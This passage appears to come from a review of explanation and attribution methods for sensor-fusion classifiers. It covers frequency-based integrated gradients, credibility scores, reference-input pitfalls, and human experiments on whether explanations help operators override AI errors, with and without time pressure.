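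A second ECG study, *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, reports a better result for Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Removing the 20% of features ranked highest cut the model's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for features chosen at random. On average, 61% of the attribution fell on the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each beat, where a cardiologist would look.

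That average covers only traces the model classified correctly, and *LiteInception* has the same restriction. For each type of aircraft fault, it takes 30 correctly diagnosed records, adds up the attributions over time to get one score per sensor, and keeps the sensors that appear in the top five for all four of its attribution methods. This list could help a mechanic understand which sensors usually indicate a fault. But an operator deciding whether to override needs to know how the attribution map looks when the diagnosis is wrong, and averages over correct diagnoses can't show that.

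### Why zero is a poor reference for a sensor

Mercier and colleagues rescaled their data, so their flat line of zeros represented the average reading. But a constant trace isn't neutral. On a heart monitor it is a flatline, and from a vibration sensor on a running engine it probably means the sensor has come loose. Höllig and colleagues point out that zero can itself be an informative anomaly, and in their generated data they drew replacement readings from the process that had produced the series.

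Replacing only part of a trace can also introduce abrupt changes that were not in the data. If software sets two seconds of a smooth temperature record to zero, the record drops suddenly and then jumps back, and a fault-detection model may react to those edges instead of to the missing readings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many attribution failures to choices like this that researchers never state, which makes the resulting maps impossible to interpret.

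Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, argue that the solution is to remove frequencies instead of moments. Any recording is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and setting one wave's strength to zero removes it without changing the others. A single reading can't be removed this way, because any value that replaces it is still a reading.

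The argument is mathematically sound, but silence at one frequency can also carry information. If a classifier uses the hum of rotors to tell drones from gulls, a recording with the hum removed still contains information about rotors, because the missing hum suggests a gull.

### Attributing to frequencies

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to frequencies and other ways of breaking up a signal. Their software converts the recording x into components z = T(x) and gives each component the attribution

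IGᵢ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[∂(f ∘ T⁻¹)/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)] dα.

Here ẑ is the reference input in the same form, and T⁻¹ turns the components back into a recording the model f accepts. The gradients come from points on the straight line between ẑ and z, as before. A complex number holds each frequency's strength and timing, and Re takes the real part of the result. The attributions still add up to the difference between the actual score and the reference score.

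Kechris and colleagues first tried this on a network they built by hand to separate rhythms of about one cycle a second from those of about four. The ordinary map highlighted evenly spaced moments, which gave them little information. The frequency map attributed the first class entirely to the one-cycle wave and the second entirely to the four-cycle wave, which exactly matched how the network worked.

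They then tested a wrist-worn sensor that shines light into the skin to measure the pulse. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest attributions changed the model's predicted heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. When they kept only the top 3%, the prediction differed from the original by 38 beats per minute with frequencies and 95 with time points.

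Some of that gap arises because a clean pulse consists mostly of two waves, one at the heart rate and one at twice the heart rate, so 3% of the frequencies can hold nearly all of it. In an eight-second recording, 3% of the time points cover only about a quarter of a second. The time map may therefore have ranked the moments correctly, even though removing the top 3% took out little of the pulse. That hardly matters to an operator, because a map of moments describes this model poorly even if its ranking is right.

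Two of their examples suggest how such a map could support an override. In the first, the prediction was off by less than one beat per minute, and the map attributed it to the two pulse frequencies. In the second, the prediction was off by 27 beats per minute, and the map attributed it to frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those from arm movement. A nurse who saw the second map would have reason to distrust the number only if something else showed where the real pulse was, because the nurse couldn't tell from the map alone whether a peak came from the heart or the arm. A motion sensor in the same device could show which.

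The same method can split a recording of brain activity into separate sources, such as a seizure or a twitching muscle. Keeping only the highest-ranked source changed a seizure detector's output by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when keeping only a randomly chosen source.

Including frequencies in an explanation doesn't always make it more faithful. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary maps with maps over both time and frequency on nine datasets and three classifiers. Average faithfulness went from 0.139 to 0.146 for LIME and from 0.131 to 0.128 for KernelSHAP, differences too small to matter. Robustness to small changes improved more clearly, from 0.58 to 0.69 for LIME. The large gain on the pulse sensor probably reflects how rhythmic a pulse is. Kechris and colleagues warn that the map will look clean but mislead if the designer breaks up the signal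 the wrong way.

### A sensor the operator knows is faulty

Suppose ice has formed on the counter-drone system's camera. The operator can see that the image is useless, but the software still labels a track "hostile". If the display shows that the label rests almost entirely on the camera, the operator has an excellent reason to reject it. This is about the best case for an attribution, because the operator has information that the model lacks, and the attribution map shows that this information matters to the label.

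The explanation helps only if the camera's bar is long when the model relied on the camera and short when it didn't. A short bar would falsely reassure the operator if the model had relied on the camera, and a long bar could lead to a needless override if the model had ignored it.

Most engineering work on sensor fusion has a different aim, which is to make the model itself cope with a bad sensor. *ReSUL* (Wang and Qin, 2026), for example, combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one and trains a network to decide, region by region, whether to keep, drop or realign a disturbed sensor's data. When the thermal image was badly out of place, the system's predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 54.6%, about seven percentage points more than the best competing system trained from the same starting point. The paper also complicates the iced-camera argument, because a displaced thermal image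 still contains the right shapes, so a fault isn't always a reason to discard a sensor's data.

Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, come closer to testing whether a score reveals a bad sensor. Their fusion model gives each sensor a credibility score, which measures how far the prediction would shift without that sensor:

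credibilityᵢ = D_KL( P(Y | all sensors) ‖ P(Y | all sensors except i) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The software divides the scores by their total so that they add up to 1.

Researchers corrupted one input at a time and checked whether it got a lower credibility score than the intact one. One dataset paired images of handwritten digits with spoken digits, and the other paired colour images of rooms with depth images. For certain classes, they swapped in an image or sound from another class. A simpler version of the system, with fixed credibility scores, often misidentified the image as the corrupted input when the sound was corrupted. The full version identified the intact input more often, though less often as corruption increased. Its accuracy on digits was still 97% under the heaviest corruption, while the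 simpler version's fell from 99% to 71%. On the room images, the two versions were about equally accurate at every level of corruption.

The model scores better on this test when it ignores the corrupted input. If a corrupted recording caused a wrong prediction and the display showed a long bar for sound, the test would count that as a failure, even though an operator would need to see that bar. Tenali and colleagues' score doesn't measure how often the corrupted sensor had the longer bar when the prediction was wrong, which is the figure that matters for overriding. The corruption was also artificial and affected the same classes in training and testing, a limit they acknowledge.

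The credibility score from their formula can also miss some of a bad sensor's influence on the result. The model uses data from every sensor to set its fusion weights, and the "without" prediction keeps those weights.

Making the scores add up to 1 can also mislead. In both cases in the next table, a system gives "hostile" a probability of 0.90.

| | Probability without camera | Probability without radar | Camera's share | Radar's share |
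|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm depends on the camera | 0.50 | 0.85 | 97% | 3% |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21% | 79% |

In the first case, an operator with an iced camera would be right to rely on the bars. In the second, the bars suggest that the alarm depends mainly on the radar, so an operator who knew the radar was faulty might override the alarm, even though the system's probability would have been almost as high without the radar. Showing the probabilities themselves would prevent this mistake.

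### When a dead sensor looks like the reference input

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a simpler experiment with a model that reads an image and a text together. As the researchers blanked out one of the two in steps of 10%, its share of the attribution fell towards zero and the other input's share rose. They present this as evidence that the scores respond to corruption, not that they are faithful. A completely blank input is identical to the reference input, so removing it can't change anything, and its share was bound to reach zero.

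The same guarantee could hide a dead sensor from an operator. Suppose a counter-drone system uses the lower of its two sensor scores, so that both sensors must agree before it raises an alarm. The radar gives 0.9, but the dead camera gives 0, so the alarm score is 0 and the label is "harmless". With zero as the reference for both sensors, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give each sensor an attribution of exactly 0, so the display doesn't show that the dead camera suppressed the alarm.

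If the camera's 0 were replaced with 0.5, the score a working camera might give for a cloudy sky, the alarm score would rise to 0.5. The camera would then get an attribution of −0.5, and the operator could see that the camera had held the alarm score down. A designer who wants to expose dead sensors therefore needs a reference input that represents a working sensor and a display that keeps negative values.

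### Tests on cameras, radio, radar and lidar

In *Visualizations of Fusion of Electro Optical (EO) and Passive Radio-Frequency (PRF) Data*, Vakil, Blasch and colleagues used a video camera and receivers that pick up radio signals without sending any, much like the sensors in a counter-drone system. Their network tracked vehicles driving in and out of a garage. Saliency maps made from the radio data alone were blank, because a network given only that data performed little better than chance. So they laid the radio data over the video frame and made one saliency map of the combination.

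When the vehicle was in plain view, the maps mostly highlighted the video. When it was hidden, they shifted towards the radio data or covered both, as one would hope if the maps followed the evidence. But Vakil and colleagues sorted the maps into categories by hand and describe the sorting as subjective. They also didn't damage either sensor, so they didn't test the harder case of a camera that keeps sending a plausible but wrong picture.

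*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to divide the output of a self-driving car's network among camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software first runs the network normally and records how each unit scaled its input. It then holds those scalings fixed and passes each sensor's data through separately. Every step is now a simple multiplication or addition, so the sensors' shares and a constant term add up exactly to the original output.

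This method can hide one sensor's effect on another. Suppose a unit passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. If the camera contributes 3 and the radar −1, the total is 2, so the unit passes it on and the shares stay at 3 and −1. If a faulty radar contributes −4 instead, the total is −1, so the unit outputs zero and both shares become zero. The shares then don't show that the radar cancelled the camera's detection at that unit. Park and colleagues tested the method by disturbing inputs and inspecting the separated outputs, and they consider it useful for diagnosing failures. That leaves open whether it would reveal a failed sensor to a driver.

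The closest match between a predicted and a measured effect comes from *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026), in which researchers had a robot arm put a cube in a bowl while they disturbed its camera view. They trained a separate model to estimate how much each disturbance contributed to failure, based on what would change without it, and compared its estimates with measurements. They also asked a general-purpose vision-language model to assign responsibility.

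| | Near-darkness | Fog | Blur | Extra object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Trained model's estimate | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Vision-language model's score | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The trained model was almost exactly right, and it can run while the robot works and stop the robot before it fails. The vision-language model got the order right but gave a nearly harmless object a third of the maximum score. An operator can also check "near-darkness" at a glance, unlike most heatmaps. However, the estimates are averages over many attempts, and the trained model learned from examples of these same disturbances, so it might give no score to a fault that wasn't among them.

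### Reliability scores built into the model

Tenali and colleagues' credibility scores are part of the fusion model, not a post-hoc explanation. Other designers have built in similar scores, whose names can overstate what they measure. *RiVaT-Fuse* (Xu, Liu and Liang, 2026) combines photographs of the retina with patients' records and computes a value between 0 and 1 that is meant to represent the reliability of the image. The model learns this value only by being trained to get the diagnosis right, without labels for image quality. Xu and colleagues say they don't treat such values as calibrated probabilities, but a doctor who saw "image reliability 0.8" on a display would very likely read it as one.

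*Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) presents a model that outputs a measure of how much its sources disagree. The model divides each source's belief among the possible labels and can leave some of it uncommitted. To calculate the conflict between two sources, it multiplies their beliefs for each pair of incompatible labels and adds the products. For example, if the radar's belief is 0.8 for "hostile" and 0.1 for "harmless", and the camera's is 0.1 and 0.7, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57.

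Usama and Jung's system recognises emotions from speech, text, video and body signals. People who reviewed the 20% of cases it flagged would have caught 80% of its errors. If the same rates held for the system that mislabels 10 of 100 tracks, an operator who checked the 20 flagged tracks would find 8 of the 10 errors. A flag would then be six times as likely on a wrong label as on a right one. That is twice the ratio for the odd heatmap in the earlier example, but less than the nine needed to justify an immediate override when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The flags would still be a good way to choose which tracks to check.

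A conflict score is also a single number, which an operator can read faster than a map. It doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so it works best for someone who can look at the sensors directly. It stays low when the sensors are wrong in the same way, for example when a hobbyist's model aircraft has the radar return and outline of a hostile drone.

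## Experiments without a deadline

Even a faithful explanation of a model is no use to an operator unless it helps them make better decisions. Testing whether it does requires human participants, and most experiments with people set no deadline. Participants, usually online volunteers, see an AI's recommendation with or without an explanation and take as long as they like to accept or reject it. These conditions favor explanations because participants have time to both read the explanation and look at the evidence. An explanation that doesn't improve decisions under these conditions might still save a hurried operator some time, but there is little reason to expect it to help them catch errors.

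None of the main experiments used live sensors or professional sensor operators. The closest substitutes were photographs and medical images, and some participants were clinicians.

### When checking becomes cheaper

By 2022, several experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. A common diagnosis was that people see that there is an explanation, assume the AI is competent, and stop thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposed instead that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. Relying on the AI takes no effort but risks an error. Solving the task alone or checking the AI's answer takes effort, which is worthwhile only if they gain something from a correct answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking noticeably easier.

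Suppose, as a rough example, that one recommendation in five is wrong and a correct answer earns 50 cents. A check that always leads to the right answer is then worth 10 cents on average. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, the same check is worth half a cent. The account therefore implies that people have little reason to check an accurate system unless its errors have very serious consequences, as they would at an airport.

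Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies that asked 731 people to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

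The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), but people who saw it on large ones (50 × 50) accepted fewer wrong exits. The estimated difference was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong exit almost six times as high without the path. Accuracy on the large mazes also rose, so participants hadn't simply become suspicious of everything.

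The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which describe a route just as completely but are tedious to follow through a maze. People who got the directions accepted about as many wrong exits as people who got no explanation. In a study of 114 people, they accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

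The researchers also asked 76 people to choose between higher pay with only the AI's suggestion and lower pay with the suggestion and an explanation. People seem to have known which explanations saved them work. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The most dramatic result came from a version of the software that turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. This result is also the least useful to a designer, because the software had the locations of the walls and marked the mistake itself. A drone classifier that could mark its own mistakes wouldn't need an operator to catch them.

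These studies make a good case that overreliance depends on effort and reward. Their implications for heatmaps are less clear. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights on influential words or patches of an image give people much less information than a highlighted path, and that real explanations are seldom as good as the simulated ones they used.

Their account does plausibly explain earlier failures. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered reading-comprehension questions with the help of written explanations that took about as much effort to read as the passages, so checking the AI was no easier than doing the task.

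Designers can also force people to engage, for instance by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance this way, but participants also followed correct advice less often. In signal detection terms, the response criterion may have shifted with no gain in sensitivity.

### Two kinds of hard decision

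Researchers in Munich found that real feature attributions helped on easy decisions rather than hard ones. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, which was right 73.7% of the time. About half also saw LIME highlights on the words that counted most for and against that prediction.

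The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people agree no more than they would by guessing at random among the five professions. Scores for the 14 biographies the AI got wrong ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did.

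On the easiest biographies with wrong predictions, people with highlights agreed with the prediction less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights agreed slightly more often. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the result is fragile. When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared the answers in each group with unaided ones, the differences between people with and without highlights weren't significant. Wrong predictions misled people at every level of difficulty, whether or not they saw highlights.

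Readers who couldn't tell a professor from a psychologist had nothing to check the highlighted words against. This was more likely the main problem than unfaithful highlights, because the model was a logistic regression that added up a weight for each word, and LIME approximates such models fairly well.

This also reconciles the biography results with the maze results. A large maze is hard because it takes a long time to solve, but it has one right answer that anyone can confirm. A biography is hard when it fits more than one profession, not when it is longer, and rereading it doesn't help. A few grey pixels that could be a drone or a gull are ambiguous in the same way.

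Zhang and colleagues analysed only the cases where the AI was wrong, so their analysis can't show whether the highlights helped participants spot errors on easy biographies or made them more willing to disagree with any prediction. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often participants overrode correct predictions.

### Heatmaps, confidence scores and similar images

Image heatmaps have had a more direct test. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph with a classifier's label and asked whether the label was right. This is the operator's accept-or-override choice with the deadline removed. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score, a definition of the label and three typical photographs of the class. Depending on their group, they also saw one of the following:

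- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the parts of the image that best preserve the label's score
- a heatmap from separate software that finds the most prominent object in a picture and ignores the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that most resembled the image, known as nearest neighbours

About half the participants judged everyday categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the rest judged dog breeds. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

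| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly from one another, even though one of them contained no information about the classifier. Nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, nothing beat the confidence score, and both Extremal Perturbation and nearest neighbours did significantly worse.

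Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heatmaps performed weakly because they often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Similar photographs can expose a mistake more directly. If the classifier calls a bird a lorikeet and the most similar photographs of lorikeets show blue and orange feathers that this bird lacks, the viewer has a reason to reject the label. With dogs, though, the most similar photographs often showed a breed so close to the real one that a layperson couldn't see the difference.

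A third of the images had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier. So someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

In such a mix, anything that makes people accept more labels lowers their score. Under the formula for a person who accepts at random, accepting 15 more labels in every hundred lowers the score by five points, about the same drop as Extremal Perturbation caused on dogs. Participants who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except those with the prominent-object heatmap, who tended to reject more. On the adversarial dogs, heatmaps and nearest neighbours both tended to make people agree with the classifier's mistakes.

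The researchers had also deliberately made the confidence score less helpful than normal. Among the unaltered photographs, they included as many confident errors and hesitant correct labels as confident correct labels and hesitant errors. To estimate performance under ordinary conditions, they left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the remaining results by how often each kind of photograph occurs.

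Heatmaps look better on those figures. On ImageNet, a program that accepted labels above a fixed confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People with confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also had a heatmap about 87% to 89%. The prominent-object heatmap, which does not explain the classifier, was among those that helped, so much of the gain may have come from directing people's attention to the object. On dogs, the program was right 81.1% of the time. People with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than that, and only those with nearest neighbours did better, at 82.9%.

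Nearest neighbours gave the best result on dogs at ordinary error rates, but one of the worst when two-thirds of the labels were wrong. This pattern would appear if nearest neighbours made people more willing to accept the AI's labels, though the adversarial images may also have been misleading in themselves.

Knowing how the explanation methods work didn't obviously help. Among 11 machine-learning researchers who judged ImageNet labels, the five with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six with nearest neighbours 76.7%, but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. How well a heatmap overlapped the object correlated only weakly with whether people made the right decision (between −0.12 and 0.22).

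### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors know far more about chest X-rays than most people know about dog breeds, so they should be better at noticing when a model relies on the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey et al., 2023) tested this by giving clinicians deliberately biased models. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

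AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a news report for radiologists, reports 572 participants at hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, two came without AI, then six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model with image explanations raised this by 4.4 percentage points, more than its predictions alone did. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that the biased models made clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, and that the explanations didn't significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

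This result seriously challenges the idea that a heatmap will expose a bad model, because the participants had medical training, time to think and a systematic flaw to find. It doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect on the errors. But the explanations accompanied higher accuracy with a good model and gave no clear protection from a bad one, which is what one would expect if they mainly made clinicians readier to accept the model's advice. The two unaided cases always came first, so practice may explain part of the gain with the standard model, but not the loss with the biased ones.

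In most other clinical experiments, the recommendation helps and the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding the maps wasn't statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons always saw them last, when any practice effect would have raised their scores. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

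*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a similar result for skin-cancer diagnosis. With an AI's support, 109 clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) rose from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought no further significant change (p = 0.34), though it increased the clinicians' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses. Balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so it could miss a change in overrides.

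### When people accept more but decide no better

A study of written explanations provides the clearest evidence that explanations can persuade people without informing them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to an innovation contest, making 3,002 decisions. They worked either without AI help, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale. The evaluators followed the recommendations more often when they saw a rationale, but they did not make better decisions than with the recommendation alone.

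*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the effect separately for subjective criteria and for objective ones, which concern measurable facts. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators with a rationale complied 12 percentage points more often than those without. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

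The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more on recommendations to reject an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override them, especially when the recommendations came with a rationale. Close reading may have led evaluators to disagree, or those who already disagreed may have been looking for reasons to support their view.

The two accounts of decision quality don't quite match. In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators with either form of AI outperformed those working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales suppressed correct overrides, and evaluators turned down more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. Correctness here means agreement with the panel, which is a reasonable standard for a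 contest but less solid than knowing whether an object was a drone.

A rationale from GPT-4 also differs from a feature attribution. It is fluent prose that doesn't necessarily reflect what produced the recommendation, and it may well be more persuasive than a bar chart of attributions.

The evidence of harm is much weaker for SHAP bars. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a judgment, saw an AI's answer and decided again. The researchers altered some inputs so that the AI was right on only half of the 12 cars, and 102 participants also saw SHAP explanations.

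On average, each participant switched from a correct judgment to wrong advice 1.0 times and from a wrong judgment to correct advice 0.6 times, so the AI did slightly more harm than good. Showing explanations barely changed either figure. Its correlation with harmful switches was 0.11 and with helpful ones 0.04, and with 200 participants neither is distinguishable from chance.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations can increase harmful switching, based on a statistical model of participants' attitudes. Participants who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent (a coefficient of 0.19). Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful switches (−0.26). It was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the outcome, and through these with more harmful switches (+0.43), for a total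 of +0.17. Multiplying 0.19 by 0.17 gives an effect of showing an explanation of about 0.03, which is close to zero.

Participants also reported their attitudes in a questionnaire after the task. Those who had followed the AI may have decided afterwards that it must be competent. The experiment randomised the explanations but not the trust, so it can't show that trust caused the switching.

### Why some experiments find a benefit

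People and AI often combine badly, which makes it harder for explanations to help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. The drone operator with the bare label fits the second pattern. The average covers many kinds of AI support, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations.

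Experiments disagree partly because the AI was wrong more often in some than in others. Suppose an explanation only makes people accept ten more recommendations in every hundred, chosen at random. That would look like a success in an experiment where the AI was usually right and a failure in one where it was usually wrong.

| Experiment | AI right | Change in correct accept-or-reject decisions per 100 |
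|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 80% | +6.0 |
| Biographies | 74% | +4.7 |
| Car prices | 50% | 0 |
| Photographs (full mix) | 33% | −3.3 |

The maze and biography results are stronger evidence than a rise in accuracy alone, because the researchers looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong.

Participants' prior knowledge explains the results better. Everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall, and most readers can tell what an easy biography describes. Lay participants recognised everyday objects but not dog breeds. Explanations helped when people could check them against something they were sure of, which fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. The clinicians with the biased models fit this pattern less well. They had relevant knowledge but didn't clearly benefit, perhaps because knowing about lungs isn't enough to recognise a model's bias from a heatmap.

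In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being non-White or female, participants overrode it more often. The recommendations they rejected would have made the most profit, so they weren't correcting errors. But the result shows that people will act on an explanation when it exposes a reason they recognise as unacceptable.

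Operators may also prefer not to look at explanations. When their bonuses depended on repayment, Chan's participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. In another experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these complemented private information and made their decisions more accurate. An operator who knows that the camera has iced over might likewise never ask for an explanation bar that appears only on request.

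## Experiments with a deadline

The lenders in Chan's experiment had time to read explanations and chose not to, whereas a hurried operator may want to read one and run out of time. Researchers have often tested how people use an AI's advice under a deadline, but most gave the advice without an explanation, and few varied both the deadline and the explanation. Haduong and Smith varied both, using a feature attribution as the explanation, but their participants judged text, not sensor data.

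### Deadlines without explanations

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then gave their own answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

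The system's answers raised accuracy at every viewing time, with the largest gain at 2 seconds. Participants still did worse than the system alone, and when it was wrong, its answer made them less accurate than they were without it. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether time pressure makes people accept more of the system's errors, because each participant saw only two wrong answers at each viewing time. An earlier version with a different face-matching test produced the same pattern but no significant effects.

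The time limit also applied only to viewing the photographs. They were gone by the time the system's answer appeared, so participants couldn't check the answer against them. An explanation that highlighted the jawline, for example, would have come too late. An operator whose drone has just flown behind a building is in much the same position.

A deadline can lead to errors by making people look at less of the image. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 people either 5 or 10 seconds to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they inspected. People with 5 seconds were worse at detecting weapons, and they uncovered less of the image when the bag contained no weapon. For half of the bags, an automated aid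 indicated "threat" or "no threat" before the image appeared. The aid was right only 85% of the time, and participants did worse with it than without it.

In each set of 60 bags, half of which held a weapon, the aid missed one weapon and raised eight false alarms. Its "no threat" messages were wrong 1 time in 23, and its "threat" messages 8 times in 37. An operator short of time would do best to check the "threat" messages, unless a missed weapon is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm.

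More reliable aids give better results. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment with medical X-rays in which a highly reliable aid reduced the harm from a shorter deadline, even though people searched the images less when they had it. Searching less does little harm when the aid is nearly always right, but it makes people less likely to catch the aid's rare errors.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. They had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's advice. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, in 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and in 60% of those where it would hit enemies but might also harm civilians or infrastructure.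 Neither the deadline nor the advice had a reported effect on these rates.

Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had 4 seconds than when they had 15 (70.8 versus 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100), and less responsible with the AI than without it (69.1 versus 75.2). Salatino and colleagues don't report how often the advice was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure led anyone to accept a bad recommendation.

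### Highlighted words and a 30-second limit

Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to judge hotel reviews of 45 to 120 words, half of them fake. About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, a third saw the verdict with LIME highlights on the words that contributed to it, and a third saw the verdict with a short written reason from ChatGPT. Everyone judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Eight reviews came with a bonus for a correct answer, eight with an added penalty for a wrong one, and eight with a bonus only for a correct answer within 30 seconds.

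The written reasons had no connection with the classifier. The researchers prompted ChatGPT to generate reasons for a given label, and it could have generated equally fluent reasons for the opposite label.

Under the 30-second limit, both RAIR (how often people switched to correct advice) and RSR (how often they kept a correct answer against wrong advice) fell in the two groups given explanations. The drops were statistically significant only in the group given written reasons (corrected p = 0.028 for RAIR and 0.009 for RSR). In the group without explanations, RAIR hardly changed and RSR fell somewhat.

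Haduong and Smith conclude that people relied more on the AI when they were in a hurry. One participant said they "just went with it" in the timed reviews. But if people had simply followed the AI more, they would also have accepted more of its correct answers, which would have raised RAIR.

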